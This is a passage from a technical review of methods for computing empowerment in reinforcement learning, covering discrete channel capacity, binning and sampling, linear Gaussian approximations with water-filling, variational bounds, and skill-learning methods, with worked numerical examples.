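| Positions of robot and box | 5.86 to 5.93 | 5.93 to 7.79 |

An immovable box makes at most 3 of the 61 cells unreachable, while a pushable one raises the number of distinguishable outcomes from 61 to about 220. Sensing an immovable box makes no difference, because the robot can't change the sensor's reading of it.

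Jung and colleagues added noise and a task in a simulated taxi world. A taxi drives on a five-by-five grid and can pick up a passenger at one of four places and deliver them to another. Because one move in five goes in a random direction, Jung and colleagues had to compute the capacity of the full channel. The world has 500 states and the taxi has six actions, so three-step empowerment involves 216 action sequences for each state.

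Empowerment was higher where a passenger was waiting and in cells up to two steps away, from which the taxi could pick the passenger up within three steps. Once the passenger was on board, the same happened around the destination. These are the subgoals a designer would choose, although the calculation included no reward. But the rise around the destination was partly a product of the setup, because a delivery ended the episode and put the taxi back in the center of the grid, an outcome it couldn't reach any other way.

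Small worlds like these also make it practical to compute empowerment repeatedly inside another search. In later work that Salge and colleagues review, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv used a genetic algorithm to design an agent's sensors. The agent was on a grid with a chemical that became weaker away from the center, and the agent's reading showed which sensor detected the highest concentration. The algorithm scored each candidate layout by its four-step empowerment, minus a small penalty for each sensor.

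Near the center, the best layouts had sensors around it. Further away, they had a cluster of sensors roughly where the center was, and at the greatest distances the cluster flattened into a line that detected only direction. The search for actuator layouts gave much less specific results, because many different layouts reached the maximum.

### Keeping only the most useful sequences

To avoid listing every long action sequence, Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a shortcut called impoverished empowerment. It works in stages:

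1. List every sequence of a few steps from the starting state.
2. Keep a small number of them, chosen because they contribute the most to empowerment.
3. List every short sequence again from the end of each one kept, and repeat the selection with these longer sequences.

Suppose each stage covers five steps and we keep 20 sequences. The first stage lists 3,125 sequences, and each later stage lists 20 times as many, or 62,500. Four stages cover 20 steps with 190,625 sequences, while a complete list would contain about 95 trillion. Jung and colleagues report that the method extended the horizon by more than a factor of ten for a similar amount of computation.

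In a deterministic world, the method keeps only one of the sequences that lead to the same state, but the set it keeps isn't necessarily varied. On the open floor, 20 neighboring end cells score the same as 20 cells spread out in every direction, although the spread-out cells are a better basis for the next stage. Salge and colleagues point out that a little noise helps. Sequences that end close together then have overlapping outcomes, so the selection favors sequences that end far apart.

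The shortcut relies on useful long sequences beginning with short ones that already look useful. Suppose a switch in one corner opens a door to another room. If none of the sequences kept in the first stage ends near the switch, later stages may never include the other room. Leaving out inputs can't increase a channel's capacity, so the result can't exceed true empowerment as long as the outcome probabilities for the remaining sequences are correct. But the result can be far too low, and the calculation would not show this.

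### Letting the agent react along the way

All of these calculations fix the action sequence in advance, which can understate an agent's control when there is noise. For example, suppose wind pushes a robot one cell left or right with equal odds, and the robot can then move one cell left or right or stay put.

If the robot has to choose its move before the wind blows, moving left and moving right can both bring it back to where it started, and the capacity is 1.27 bits. If it can see where the wind has taken it, it can choose among three rules: go back to the start, stay where the wind has put it, or continue one cell further. These rules always leave the robot zero, one and two cells from the start, respectively, so their outcomes never overlap and the capacity is $\log_2 3 = 1.58$ bits.

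In their 2013 review, Salge and colleagues expected feedback to make little difference in most scenarios but to greatly increase the computation. With five actions and five possible sensor readings at each step, listing every three-step action sequence would produce 125 entries, while listing every rule that specifies an action for each history of readings would produce about $5\times10^{21}$.

*Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation* (Tiomkin, Salge and Polani, 2025) defines a version of empowerment that includes feedback and derives equations for computing it numerically. The paper tests it on a windy bridge, in a hallway with obstacles and random disturbances, and in a race where another agent occasionally interfered. This version guided the agent more reliably than empowerment with fixed action sequences, which can underestimate the agent's control where one bad push is irreversible.

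In a deterministic world the two versions give the same value, so the results for the maze and the boxes don't change. So far, the new version works only in discrete worlds.

### Why continuous worlds need noise

The angle of a pendulum or the speed of a car can take any value in a range, which creates a problem separate from the amount of computation. If there is no noise and the agent can choose its actions with unlimited precision, it can encode any amount of information in the digits of a single number, so its empowerment is infinite.

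A simulation with a finite list of actions has a milder form of the same problem. Almost every action sequence leads to a slightly different state, so empowerment is close to the logarithm of the number of sequences from every starting state. This makes it useless for choosing between states.

Adding noise solves this by making nearby outcomes hard to tell apart. The noise can represent imprecise sensors or motors, but its size affects the answer. Suppose one action moves a cart one centimeter further than another. If the noise has a standard deviation of a tenth of a centimeter, the choice between them conveys almost exactly 1 bit. If the standard deviation is one centimeter, it conveys only 0.16 bits.

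Jung and colleagues had no systematic way to set the noise level, so they chose it for each task by trial and error. In a continuous world, even an exact calculation of the agent's empowerment therefore depends on the assumed noise level.

### Dividing the range into bins

The simplest method for a continuous world is to divide each variable's range into bins and treat every bin as one state. We can then use the calculation for discrete worlds. This is accurate if the agent's sensors report the same bins, but otherwise the bin boundaries can create differences that don't exist in the world.

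Salge and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that moves along a line in steps of 0.2, while the program rounds its position to the nearest whole number. The agent's control over its position is the same everywhere on the line, but the rounding makes it appear to vary. From 1.0, the agent can move to 0.8 or 1.2, which both round to 1, so it appears to have no control. From 1.5, it can move to 1.3 or 1.7, which round to 1 and 2, so it appears to have 1 bit of control.

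Smaller bins reduce this problem but need more samples. Suppose we divide a pendulum's angle into 36 bins and its speed into 20, which makes 720 combined bins, and try each of five actions once. If the outcomes are spread evenly at random over the bins, whatever the action, there is a 98.6 per cent chance that all five land in different bins. Each action then seems to have its own outcome, and the estimate is 2.32 bits when the true value is zero. The same would happen in every state, so the map would again be flat.

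We could also use unequal bins that each contain about the same number of samples. This uses the data more evenly, but Salge and colleagues warn against choosing new bins for each state, because the results would no longer be comparable.

They also explain why a more robust estimator, the Kraskov-Stögbauer-Grassberger method, doesn't solve the problem. It needs samples from a fixed joint distribution of actions and outcomes, while the search for capacity changes the distribution of actions at every iteration.

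*Approximation of Empowerment in the Continuous Domain* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2012) tested how the number of bins affects empowerment estimates for a pendulum. With 36 bins for the angle and none for the speed, the map of one-step empowerment was little more than a simple wave. Two speed bins, one for each direction, added some structure. With 20 speed bins, the map resembled one from a method without bins, but it took even longer to compute.

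### Sampling from a known distribution

The sampling method of Jung and colleagues evaluates every sample under every action sequence's outcome distribution. It needs a formula for those distributions but no bins. Jung and colleagues assumed that each sequence leads to a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, around its expected outcome.

For 3,125 sequences and 100 samples from each, this takes $3{,}125^2\times100$, or about 977 million, density values for a single state. The values don't change between iterations, so the program can calculate them once and store them. But at eight bytes each they take up about 7.8 gigabytes, and every iteration must read all of them.

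Jung and colleagues therefore used far fewer sequences in their experiments. To look further ahead without adding actions, they held each action for several simulation steps where necessary. They drew 200 samples per sequence and tested three tasks:

| | Pendulum | Bicycle | Acrobot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in a sequence | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Choices for each action | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Number of sequences | 125 | 125 | 243 |
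| Density values per state | 3.1 million | 3.1 million | 11.8 million |
| Noise variance | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.01 |

Empowerment assigns a value to each state but doesn't determine which action to take. Jung and colleagues used a greedy controller, which computes the empowerment of the state each action would lead to and picks the action with the highest value. The pendulum has five actions, so every decision requires five empowerment calculations.

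The pendulum starts out hanging down, and its motor is too weak to lift it in one go. The greedy controller swung it back and forth until it had enough energy, then balanced it upright. The movement was close to the optimum that Jung and colleagues computed separately for the explicit goal of getting the pendulum upright quickly.

The bicycle has to stay upright while moving forward. Empowerment drops to zero once the bicycle has fallen, because no action makes any difference after that. The controller kept it upright for 20 seconds from a wide range of starting angles and speeds. Many of the failures were physically unavoidable, but in one case the bicycle recovered from a roll in one direction and fell from the same roll in the other. When Jung and colleagues repeated the test with more samples, it recovered from both, so the failure came from sampling error.

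The acrobot is a two-part pendulum, like a gymnast on a high bar, with a motor only at the hips. It swung up and balanced in a handstand, but one of its three actions was a balancing controller that the researchers had designed for positions near the handstand. Empowerment guided the acrobot to the region where this controller works and usually selected it there.

The sampling method works with any distribution that we can draw from and evaluate, so it doesn't need the Gaussian assumption. The sampling error shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many samples, but taking more samples doesn't correct a wrong noise level or distribution. All three tasks involve staying in control of an unstable system, where high empowerment and success are likely to coincide. Jung and colleagues point out that empowerment would fail if the goal were to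 hold the pendulum at an arbitrary slanted angle.

### Replacing the list of sequences with a matrix

Salge and colleagues found a much faster method by assuming that small changes in the actions have proportional effects on the final state. They put all the actions over the horizon into one vector $A$ and describe the final state as

$$S = TA + Z.$$

The matrix $T$ contains the effect of every action on every state variable, and $Z$ is Gaussian noise. The state the agent would reach without acting only adds a constant, which doesn't affect the information. Because the actions can be any real numbers, Salge and colleagues limit the average sum of the actions' squares to a value $P$, which they call power. Otherwise the agent could make the noise irrelevant by using larger and larger actions.

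A standard technique, singular value decomposition, then splits the channel into independent parts. Each part is a combination of actions that moves the state in its own direction, and its singular value $\sigma_i$ measures how strongly it does so. If the noise has variance $N$ in every direction and part $i$ gets power $P_i$, the capacity is

$$C = \max_{P_1+P_2+\dots\le P}\ \sum_i \tfrac12\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{\sigma_i^2P_i}{N}\right).$$

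Salge and colleagues print this formula with $\sigma_i$ instead of $\sigma_i^2$. The square follows from $S=TA+Z$, because doubling an effect quadruples its variance.

The best way to divide the power is called water-filling. Each part gets $P_i=\max(0,\ \mu-N/\sigma_i^2)$, where we choose the level $\mu$ so that the total is $P$. At first, all the power goes to the strongest part. Once the benefit of adding more there falls to the benefit of adding it to the next strongest part, the two share the rest.

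For example, a floating robot might have two thrusters that each push it mostly along one axis and a little along the other:

$$T=\begin{pmatrix}1.5&0.5\\0.5&1.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

Firing both thrusters equally moves the robot diagonally, and their effects add up, giving a singular value of 2. Firing them in opposite directions moves it along the other diagonal, where their effects partly cancel and the singular value is 1. If the noise variance is 1, the stronger direction gets all the power until total power exceeds 0.75.

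With a power of 0.5, the capacity is $\tfrac12\log_2(1+4\times0.5)=0.79$ bits. With a power of 3, the strong direction gets 1.875 and the weak one gets 1.125, so the capacity is $1.54+0.54=2.09$ bits. The calculation doesn't require listing action sequences, even though the robot can choose from infinitely many combinations of thrust.

If the noise is larger in some directions than in others, or is correlated across variables, we can first change coordinates to make it the same in every direction. This leaves the mutual information unchanged. But every direction the agent can influence must have some noise, or the capacity is infinite.

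### What happens to the pendulum

For a pendulum of length $\ell$, the state consists of the angle and the angular speed. With three actions, each lasting a time $\Delta t$, the matrix is

$$T=\Delta t\begin{pmatrix}2\Delta t&\Delta t&0\\[2pt] 1+(\Delta t)^2\frac{g}{\ell}\cos\varphi&1&1\end{pmatrix},$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $\varphi$ is the angle from upright that the pendulum would reach after two steps without a push. Only the bottom left entry depends on the state. It describes how gravity amplifies or weakens the effect of the first push, which takes three steps to show up. With a shorter horizon, the matrix is the same everywhere and the map is flat.

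Take a pendulum about five meters long, with steps of half a second and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both variables. The empowerment at rest is:

| Power $P$ | Upright | Hanging down |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.60 bits | 0.39 bits |
| 1 | 4.06 bits | 4.18 bits |

The upright position ranks above the bottom position when power is low, but below it when power is high. When the pendulum is upright, gravity amplifies the first push, so the largest singular value is higher than at the bottom, and this value determines the ranking at low power. But the pushes also tend to change angle and speed together, which keeps the second singular value low. At the bottom, the agent can set angle and speed more independently, and with enough power this outweighs the stronger amplification at the top.

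Salge and colleagues found the same reversal in their maps, and it changed the pendulum's behavior. They ran a greedy controller with power levels and time steps from 0.1 to 1.5. In some runs the pendulum swung up and balanced, in others it kept rotating or oscillating, and in some high-power runs it never left the bottom. Every power level had at least one time step that led to balancing, so the pendulum was always able to reach the top, and the failures came from the empowerment maps.

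With very short time steps, the map drove the pendulum straight towards the top. The pendulum stopped where the motor and gravity balanced, because the map didn't reward swinging back first. Very long time steps made the linear approximation inaccurate and produced spurious ripples in the map.

Salge and colleagues also estimated the matrix by linear regression instead of deriving it from equations. They used 625 simulated trials per starting state, each with four actions. The matrix has only eight entries, so they needed far fewer trials than a general method would. When the trials covered a regular grid of actions, the map closely resembled the one from the equations. With 625 random combinations of actions, the map was much noisier, and the pendulum usually failed to balance.

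Computing a full map for more than two time steps took days with either binning or Jung and colleagues' sampling method, but less than a second with the matrix, so the controller could run in real time. Salge and colleagues didn't calculate an exact speedup, because the methods use different parameters and don't compute quite the same quantity.

The maps from all the methods agreed on the main features for a weak motor: low empowerment at the bottom, high empowerment at the top, and a ridge leading up to it. This agreement is encouraging, but it covers only one simple system, and there was no exact answer to compare the maps with. Salge and colleagues derived no error bounds for the linear method.

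Collisions are the most serious problem, because a tiny change in an action can decide whether the agent hits something. No single matrix describes both outcomes, and the error can be arbitrarily large. In the box world, the robot can push the box only once it touches it, and a linear approximation smooths out this sudden change. The limit on average power is also unrealistic for most motors, which have a hard maximum.

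Binning and sampling are now mainly of historical interest for handling continuous worlds. Tiomkin and colleagues name the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm as the method for discrete worlds and Gaussian channel capacity as the method for continuous ones. The exponential growth in the number of sequences is still a problem in discrete worlds, and it limited Mylonas and Moreno-Bote's 2026 grid experiment to five steps.

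### Sensitivities over longer horizons

Working out the pendulum's matrix by hand is tedious even for four steps. The chain rule from calculus does the same for any horizon. Let $F_k$ be the matrix of derivatives of the next state with respect to the state at step $k$, and $G_k$ the derivatives with respect to the action. The effect of action $k$ on the state after $n$ steps is then

$$\frac{\partial s_n}{\partial a_k}=F_{n-1}F_{n-2}\cdots F_{k+1}G_k.$$

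*Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (2024), by Tiomkin, Nemenman, Polani and Tishby, computes empowerment from sensitivities of this kind. For a pendulum with a horizon of 100 steps, this takes about 100 multiplications of small matrices and one singular value decomposition. The amount of computation grows only linearly with the horizon.

The formula also explains why empowerment is often high in unstable states. If small disturbances grow over time, the product of the $F$ matrices is large, and a small early action has a large effect later.

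But errors grow in the same way. If we release a one-meter pendulum from rest, 0.01 radians from upright, the linear formula predicts that it will turn about 12.6 radians, or two full rotations, in 2.5 seconds. A real pendulum without a motor can't complete even one, because it doesn't have the energy to pass the top. For smooth dynamics, Taylor's theorem bounds the error of a linear prediction, but the bound gets looser with larger actions and longer horizons. At a collision, the derivatives may not exist at all.

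### Learning coordinates in which the channel is linear

A system that is far from linear in its ordinary variables may be close to linear in others. *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (2021), by Zhao, Lu, Abbeel and Tiomkin, uses neural networks to look for such variables. The networks convert states and action sequences into vectors, and are trained to make the final state's vector close to a matrix times the action vector. The matrix can depend on the starting state. Its singular values and water-filling then give the capacity, as before. Zhao and colleagues used the method to balance simulated systems and also estimated empowerment from camera images.

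This calculation gives the exact capacity of the fitted channel, which may differ from the real channel's. A good fit in the new coordinates doesn't by itself limit the difference. Capacity depends on the size of the actions' effects relative to the noise, so a network that stretches its coordinates without stretching the noise would make the agent appear more powerful.

The networks learn from examples of states, actions and outcomes, so the method doesn't require equations of motion, but the examples must include different actions in similar states. If the training data come from an agent that always does the same thing in the same situation, the matrix for that situation is largely a guess.

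## Experiments that learn a bound on empowerment

The capacity of a fitted channel can be higher or lower than the agent's true empowerment, and the calculation doesn't show which. Variational methods instead learn a lower bound, which can't exceed the true value. They need samples of actions and their outcomes, but not a formula for the environment's probabilities or a list of every action sequence.

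### Guessing the action from the outcome

Mutual information is symmetric, so we can measure an agent's control by how well the outcome identifies the action:

$$I(A;S'\mid s)=H(A\mid s)-H(A\mid S',s).$$

The entropy of the actions, $H(A\mid s)$, is the easier part, because we choose their distribution. The remaining entropy depends on $p(a\mid s',s)$, the probability that the agent took $a$ given that it went from $s$ to $s'$. Bayes' rule gives

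$$p(a\mid s',s)=\frac{p(a\mid s)\,p(s'\mid a,s)}{\sum_{a'}p(a'\mid s)\,p(s'\mid a',s)}.$$

If $a$ is a whole sequence of actions, the sum covers every possible sequence, so it grows exponentially with the horizon.

David Barber and Felix Agakov showed in 2003 how to avoid this sum. We replace the unknown probability with a guess, $q(a\mid s',s)$, from a neural network called the decoder. For any decoder at all,

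$$I(A;S'\mid s)\;\ge\;H(A\mid s)+\mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 q(a\mid s',s)\big].$$

The gap between the two sides is the average Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the true probabilities $p(a\mid s',s)$ and the decoder's estimates. KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative, which proves the inequality. It is zero only when the distributions are the same, so the bound is tight when the decoder gives the correct probabilities for every outcome that can occur.

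Changing the decoder doesn't affect the true mutual information, so any change that raises the bound brings it closer to that value. We can train the decoder by giving it the start and end of many trials and adjusting it to assign higher probability to the actions the agent took.

Suppose the robot at the sticky door chooses to stay or go with equal probability. If it gets through, it must have tried to go. If it remains, the probability that it chose to stay is two thirds. The table shows the bound for decoders that assign different probabilities to "stay" when the robot remains.

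| Decoder's probability of "stay" | Lower bound (bits) | Gap (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 0.67 (correct) | 0.31 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| 0.99 | −0.67 | 0.98 |

An overconfident decoder can even make the bound negative, although mutual information never is.

The inequality holds for the average over all possible trials. A large network can memorize which action led to which outcome in its training trials and score far too high on them, so we have to test it on new ones. The logarithmic limit on guaranteed bounds assumes that we know nothing about the distribution, but here we know the probability of drawing each action. If we draw from a trillion equally likely action sequences and the decoder correctly identifies 1,000 new ones in a row, that is strong evidence for nearly 40 bits.

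The bound is a lower bound on empowerment only if we choose the actions ourselves or rule out any common cause outside the recorded state. For the log of the original conveyor-belt corridor, for example, it can reach a full bit even though the robot controls nothing.

### Estimating empowerment from images

*Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015) used this bound to estimate empowerment from images. Its decoder predicts an action sequence one action at a time. With five possible actions and a horizon of five steps, it produces five sets of five probabilities instead of one set of 3,125.

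They also need to find the best distribution of action sequences. For a given decoder, this distribution favors sequences that the decoder can easily recognize from their outcomes:

$$\omega^*(a\mid s)=\frac{1}{Z(s)}\exp\Big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ln q(a\mid s,s')\big]\Big).$$

The optimization can diverge unless the entropy of the actions is limited, and this limit introduces the weight $\beta$. The scaling factor $Z(s)$ is again a sum over all sequences. To avoid computing it, Mohamed and Rezende train a network to match the exponent with the logarithm of an ordinary probability distribution plus a number $\psi(s)$ that depends only on the state. If the match is perfect, $\psi(s)=\ln Z(s)$, and the empowerment estimate is $\psi(s)/\beta$. After training, one run of this network estimates the empowerment of a state.

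Going from five steps to ten makes the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm's list of sequences 3,125 times as long, but only doubles the computation in Mohamed and Rezende's sequence networks. Their method also doesn't have to list states, which would be impossible for images. There are $2^{400}$ possible black-and-white images of just 20 by 20 pixels.

However, fitting $\psi(s)$ adds an error that can go in either direction, so the final estimate is no longer a guaranteed lower bound.

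Mohamed and Rezende compared their empowerment estimates with exact values in rooms with at most 400 states and a horizon of five. The agent saw only images, while the exact calculation used the full dynamics. Both the estimates and the exact values peaked at the center of a large room, at the center of a cross-shaped room, and near the doors between two rooms. For the two-room world, the correlation between them was 1.00 and the $R^2$ was 0.90. A consistent error in level or scale would produce an $R^2$ below the correlation without changing which state the agent prefers.

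They then tried worlds that were too large for the exact calculation. Empowerment was high around a key until the agent picked it up, and then around the door that the key opened. In a maze filling with lava, an agent that chose the action with the highest expected empowerment walled itself off in a corridor. In a physics simulation, the agent learned to escape a predator. These behaviors are sensible, but they don't show how close the estimates were to the true values.

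The agent doesn't need to return to exactly the same state for every trial, because the method uses one network for all states, and trials from similar states improve each other's estimates. This works only if actions have similar effects in states that look similar, which isn't true in the building with reversed controls. The agent still has to try a wide range of action sequences, and the method fixes each sequence in advance.

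Mohamed and Rezende show that in deterministic worlds, we can find the best distribution by weighting each sequence by one over the number of sequences that reach the same end state. With two steps on the open floor, five sequences bring the robot back to its starting cell and one takes it two cells to the left. Each of those five therefore gets a fifth of the weight of going left twice, and the robot is equally likely to end in each of the 13 cells it can reach. But this method requires counting sequences, so it doesn't help when the dynamics are unknown.

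### Using a differentiable model

Karl, Benbouzid and colleagues (2017), in *Unsupervised Real-Time Control through Variational Empowerment*, use the same bound with a model of the environment that must be differentiable, so that we can calculate how a small change in the action would change the outcome. One simulated trial then also gives information about nearby actions, and we can improve the decoder and the distribution of actions together. Karl and colleagues contrast this with Mohamed and Rezende's approach, where optimizing the distribution without a model would make the actions as random as possible unless their entropy were limited.

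They also avoid long action sequences by estimating empowerment for a single step and training a policy to maximize its sum over the states it visits. Changing the policy's horizon doesn't require a new decoder. The sum differs from empowerment over many steps, so they compared the two on a ball in a box with a horizon of ten and on a pendulum with a horizon of five. The ball spent its time in very similar places under both, and both maps for the pendulum peaked at the upright position, with a path leading up to it.

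The method requires a good model whose state contains everything relevant to the next step. Karl and colleagues used the known equations for the pendulum and learned the model from recorded observations and actions in the other experiments. A ball moved toward the middle of its box, because a wall cancels any push against it. Four balls sharing a box, each with 44 sensor readings, avoided the walls and moved closer together, because balls change each other's distance readings more when they are near. A two-legged robot with 24 readings learned to keep its balance.

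After training, the robot runs only the policy, so it doesn't need to compute empowerment while it acts. Karl and colleagues judged the method by the robot's behavior and by maps of empowerment. They didn't compare the estimates with exact values.

Their decoder is also limited to describing the likely actions as a single bell curve, which fits poorly if two very different actions lead to the same place. Suppose an outcome follows equally often from actions near −1 and near +1, with a standard deviation of 0.1 around each. A bell curve has only one peak, so even the best one has to cover the gap between them, which makes the bound about 2.3 bits too low for that outcome. More training doesn't reduce this error.

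### From action sequences to skills

An agent following a fixed action sequence can't respond to a gust of wind. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (2016) therefore replaced action sequences with options, usually called skills in later work, which are policies that can react to what happens along the way. *Hierarchical Empowerment* (2023) treats the choice of skill as a message sent over a noisy channel and the final state as the message received.

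A skillset consists of a probability distribution over skills $Z$ and a policy $\pi(a\mid s,z)$ that picks actions from the current state and the chosen skill. Its mutual information, $I(Z;S_n\mid s_0)$, measures how well the state after $n$ steps identifies the skill. For example, 3 bits is equivalent to eight skills whose outcomes never overlap. Empowerment is the largest mutual information that any skillset can achieve from $s_0$.

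Suppose an agent has four equally likely skills. One leads to state A, one to B, and the other two to C. The choice of skill has 2 bits of entropy, but after seeing C we still have 1 bit of uncertainty about which skill the agent used. The agent reaches C half the time, so the mutual information between skill and state is $2-0.5=1.5$ bits. If the fourth skill led to a new state D instead, the mutual information would be 2 bits.

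A learned bound can make this improvement look harmful. Earlier methods alternate between training the decoder on the current skillset and using the decoder to reward changes to the policy. The decoder has learned that C indicates the third or fourth skill with equal probability, but it has never seen the fourth skill lead to D. If it gives all four skills equal probability at D, the bound for the new skillset is

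$$2+\tfrac14(0+0-1-2)=1.25\text{ bits}.$$

This is less than the 1.5 bits for the old skillset, so the search would reject the change. If the decoder gives the fourth skill a probability of only 1 per cent at D, the bound falls to 0.09 bits.

*Learning Large Skillsets in Stochastic Settings with Empowerment* (Levy, Allievi and Konidaris, 2024) argues that this is why earlier methods often end up with skillsets close to the ones they started with. The paper makes a related criticism of methods that reward an agent for reaching a chosen goal state. Those methods in effect use a fixed decoder, built on the assumption that each skill ends near its own goal. This works well in deterministic environments. But if a skill reliably takes the agent to a particular room while chance determines the exact spot, the decoder scores much of that control as failure.

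### Why Skillset Empowerment needs a simulator

Levy and colleagues' method, Skillset Empowerment, fits the decoder to each skillset it evaluates. In the four-skill example, the new decoder would learn that D indicates the fourth skill, so the bound would be the correct 2 bits. With ideal training, this bound is at least as tight as those of the earlier methods, because the decoder could still make the same guesses as the earlier decoders if those were best.

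The drawback is that every skillset needs its own trials. To estimate the mutual information of one skillset in one state, we have to repeatedly start from that state, choose a skill at random, run it and record where it ends. One run isn't enough, because it doesn't show whether other skills lead to the same place or whether the same skill would end somewhere else next time.

The search then repeats this for many skillsets. Skillset Empowerment treats all the parameters of the policy network as one large action, and the reward for that action is the bound on the resulting skillset's mutual information. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't suit this problem, because changing the policy also changes the correct decoder and therefore the reward for every outcome.

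A policy network can have thousands of parameters, and the search requires estimating how changes to them affect the mutual information. Testing one small change to each of 5,000 parameters, with 1,000 runs per change, takes five million runs from the same state for one round of improvement. At ten seconds per run, a physical robot would need about 19 months, even if it could return to its starting state instantly.

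Levy and colleagues therefore assume access to a model of the environment's dynamics that can supply these runs. A simulator that can save and restore its state can produce them with computation alone. A robot that sees through a camera would need a model that predicts images, including all the random details unrelated to the robot's actions.

### Latent-Predictive Empowerment

*Latent-Predictive Empowerment* (Levy, Allievi and Konidaris, 2024) replaces the simulator with a model that is easier to learn. Given the starting state and the actions, the model predicts a latent state, which is a short code for the final state. This code can leave out anything that doesn't help distinguish the skills, such as a television flickering in the background.

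The objective rewards a skillset if its skills lead to different predicted codes, and subtracts a penalty if those codes don't match the codes of the states the agent actually reaches. Without the penalty, the model could assign every skill its own code even if all the skills led to the same state.

Let each skill be a fixed action sequence $a_z$. Let $m(c\mid s_0,a_z)$ be the predicted probability of code $c$, and let $e(c\mid s_n)$ be the probability that an encoder gives to that code after seeing the real final state. If we measure the mismatch by KL divergence, the objective is

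$$J=I(Z;C\mid s_0)-\mathbb{E}_{z,s_n}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(m(c\mid s_0,a_z)\,\|\,e(c\mid s_n)\big)\Big].$$

Writing out the two terms and cancelling what they share gives

$$J=\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{e(c\mid s_n)}{p(c\mid s_0)}\right],$$

where $p(c\mid s_0)$ is the average probability of the code over all skills. This is Barber and Agakov's bound again, with the predicted code in place of the action and the encoder in place of the decoder. It can't exceed the mutual information between the predicted code and the final state. That in turn can't exceed the mutual information between the skill and the final state, because the prediction uses only the starting state and the skill's actions.

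So $J$ never exceeds the mutual information of a skillset if we compute its averages exactly. The two are equal if the encoder gives the correct probability of each code for every final state and the codes preserve every difference between skills that affects the final state. If the networks can meet both conditions for the best skillset, maximizing $J$ gives the same maximum as the original objective. Otherwise, the search may select a smaller skillset that is easier to encode.

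In the four-skill example, suppose the model gives each skill its own code, although two of them reach C. The predicted codes then contain 2 bits about the skill. At C, the encoder does best by giving each of the two codes a probability of one half. The mismatch is 1 bit for these two skills and zero for the others, so the average penalty is 0.5 bits and the objective is 1.5 bits, which is correct. If the model gives both skills the same code instead, the information is 1.5 bits and there is no penalty, so using separate codes for the two skills doesn't increase the objective.

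Giving every state the same code doesn't help either. The penalty would be zero, but so would the information.

The predictive model can learn from ordinary runs, each with a starting state, a sequence of actions and a final state. Once it has learned enough, we can use it to compare many skillsets without executing each one many times in the real environment. But the runs have to include a wide range of actions.

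Levy and colleagues tested the method in several settings, including some with high-dimensional observations and highly random dynamics. It learned skillsets about as large as those of the leading method with access to the real dynamics, and it outperformed other model-based approaches. They measure size in nats, so a skillset that is 1 nat larger has about 2.7 times as many distinct skills.

This is good evidence that finding a large skillset doesn't require a full simulator. It is weaker evidence for mapping empowerment across an environment, because the agents learned skills from a single starting state. The skills were also open-loop, so they couldn't react to new observations, even though that ability was the reason for moving from action sequences to skills.

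### When a bound ranks states wrongly

A high lower bound that holds up on new trials is good evidence that an agent has influence, but a low one may just mean the decoder is poor. This matters most when we compare states. Suppose an agent has 3 bits of empowerment in a workshop and 2 bits in a corridor. If the bound is 1.5 bits too low in the workshop and only 0.2 bits too low in the corridor, the estimates are 1.5 and 1.8 bits, and an agent that seeks the higher estimate will leave the workshop for the corridor.

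A constant error would be harmless for this purpose, but the error is likely to be larger in states with more options. A larger set of skills is harder to tell apart, several actions may lead to the same outcome, and the agent needs more trials to cover every skill. The decoder is also likely to be worse in states the agent rarely visits. A low estimate can then discourage further visits and keep the agent from collecting the data that would correct it.

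Mohamed and Rezende's comparison with exact values is reassuring for small rooms, but exact values are usually unavailable for large environments. A learned lower bound also doesn't provide an upper limit on capacity, as the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm does. If a larger decoder or more training raises the bound, the earlier bound was too low. If the bound stays the same, it may still be too low, because both decoders may share the same weakness.

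### Successors in 2025 and 2026

Because skill learning with these bounds gave inconsistent results, many researchers changed the objective. Some added exploration bonuses, while others replaced mutual information with objectives based on distances between states, according to *Representation Learning and Skill Discovery with Empowerment* (Levy, Allievi and Konidaris, 2025). Levy and colleagues argue that the loose bound was a key reason for the poor results and that empowerment itself can work. Their newer method again fits the decoder to each policy it evaluates, and learned significantly more skills than leading alternatives.

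They also prove that an agent can't gain average empowerment by giving the same internal description to observations that call for different predictions.

*Can a MISL Fly?* (2024) keeps mutual information but replaces the usual decoder with a contrastive test. A network picks the skill the agent used from among randomly chosen ones by checking which best matches the change in the agent's state. This avoids modeling the full distribution of skills, and the resulting algorithm is simpler than a leading method based on distances. But the estimate from a standard contrastive test with $K$ candidates can't exceed $\log_2 K$ bits, so 256 candidates give at most 8 bits, however much control the agent has.

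Most of these methods look for a good skillset from a given starting state, not for the states where the best possible skillset is largest. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) use "effective empowerment" for the information that a particular skillset achieves and "potential empowerment" for the maximum over all skillsets, which corresponds to Klyubin and colleagues' original idea. They know of no earlier work that maximizes potential empowerment at scale in high-dimensional continuous worlds. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar distinction for single actions, where the information under the agent's own policy is a lower bound on empowerment.

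Ji and colleagues also address the old observation that highly empowered states tend to be central. For every state, they consider all the distributions of future states that different policies can produce. They prove that a state with high potential empowerment lies at the center of a large region of these distributions. In worlds with finitely many states, high empowerment guarantees some ability to adapt to unknown rewards, provided the rewards don't favor particular directions. This guarantee fails in continuous worlds, where even an exact estimate of empowerment can be a poor guide to useful control. An agent can have unlimited empowerment in a state and still gain almost nothing in reward, for instance if its choices make only tiny differences that it can detect perfectly.

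*Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) proposes SEE, an algorithm that pursues both kinds of empowerment. One policy learns skills, and another moves the agent toward states where those skills have more distinct outcomes. To estimate a state's empowerment, SEE draws $K$ skills and averages their learned values, which predict how much information each skill will convey about future states. This takes $K$ network evaluations instead of repeated trials from that state. The average is meant as a lower bound, but errors in the learned values can raise or lower it.

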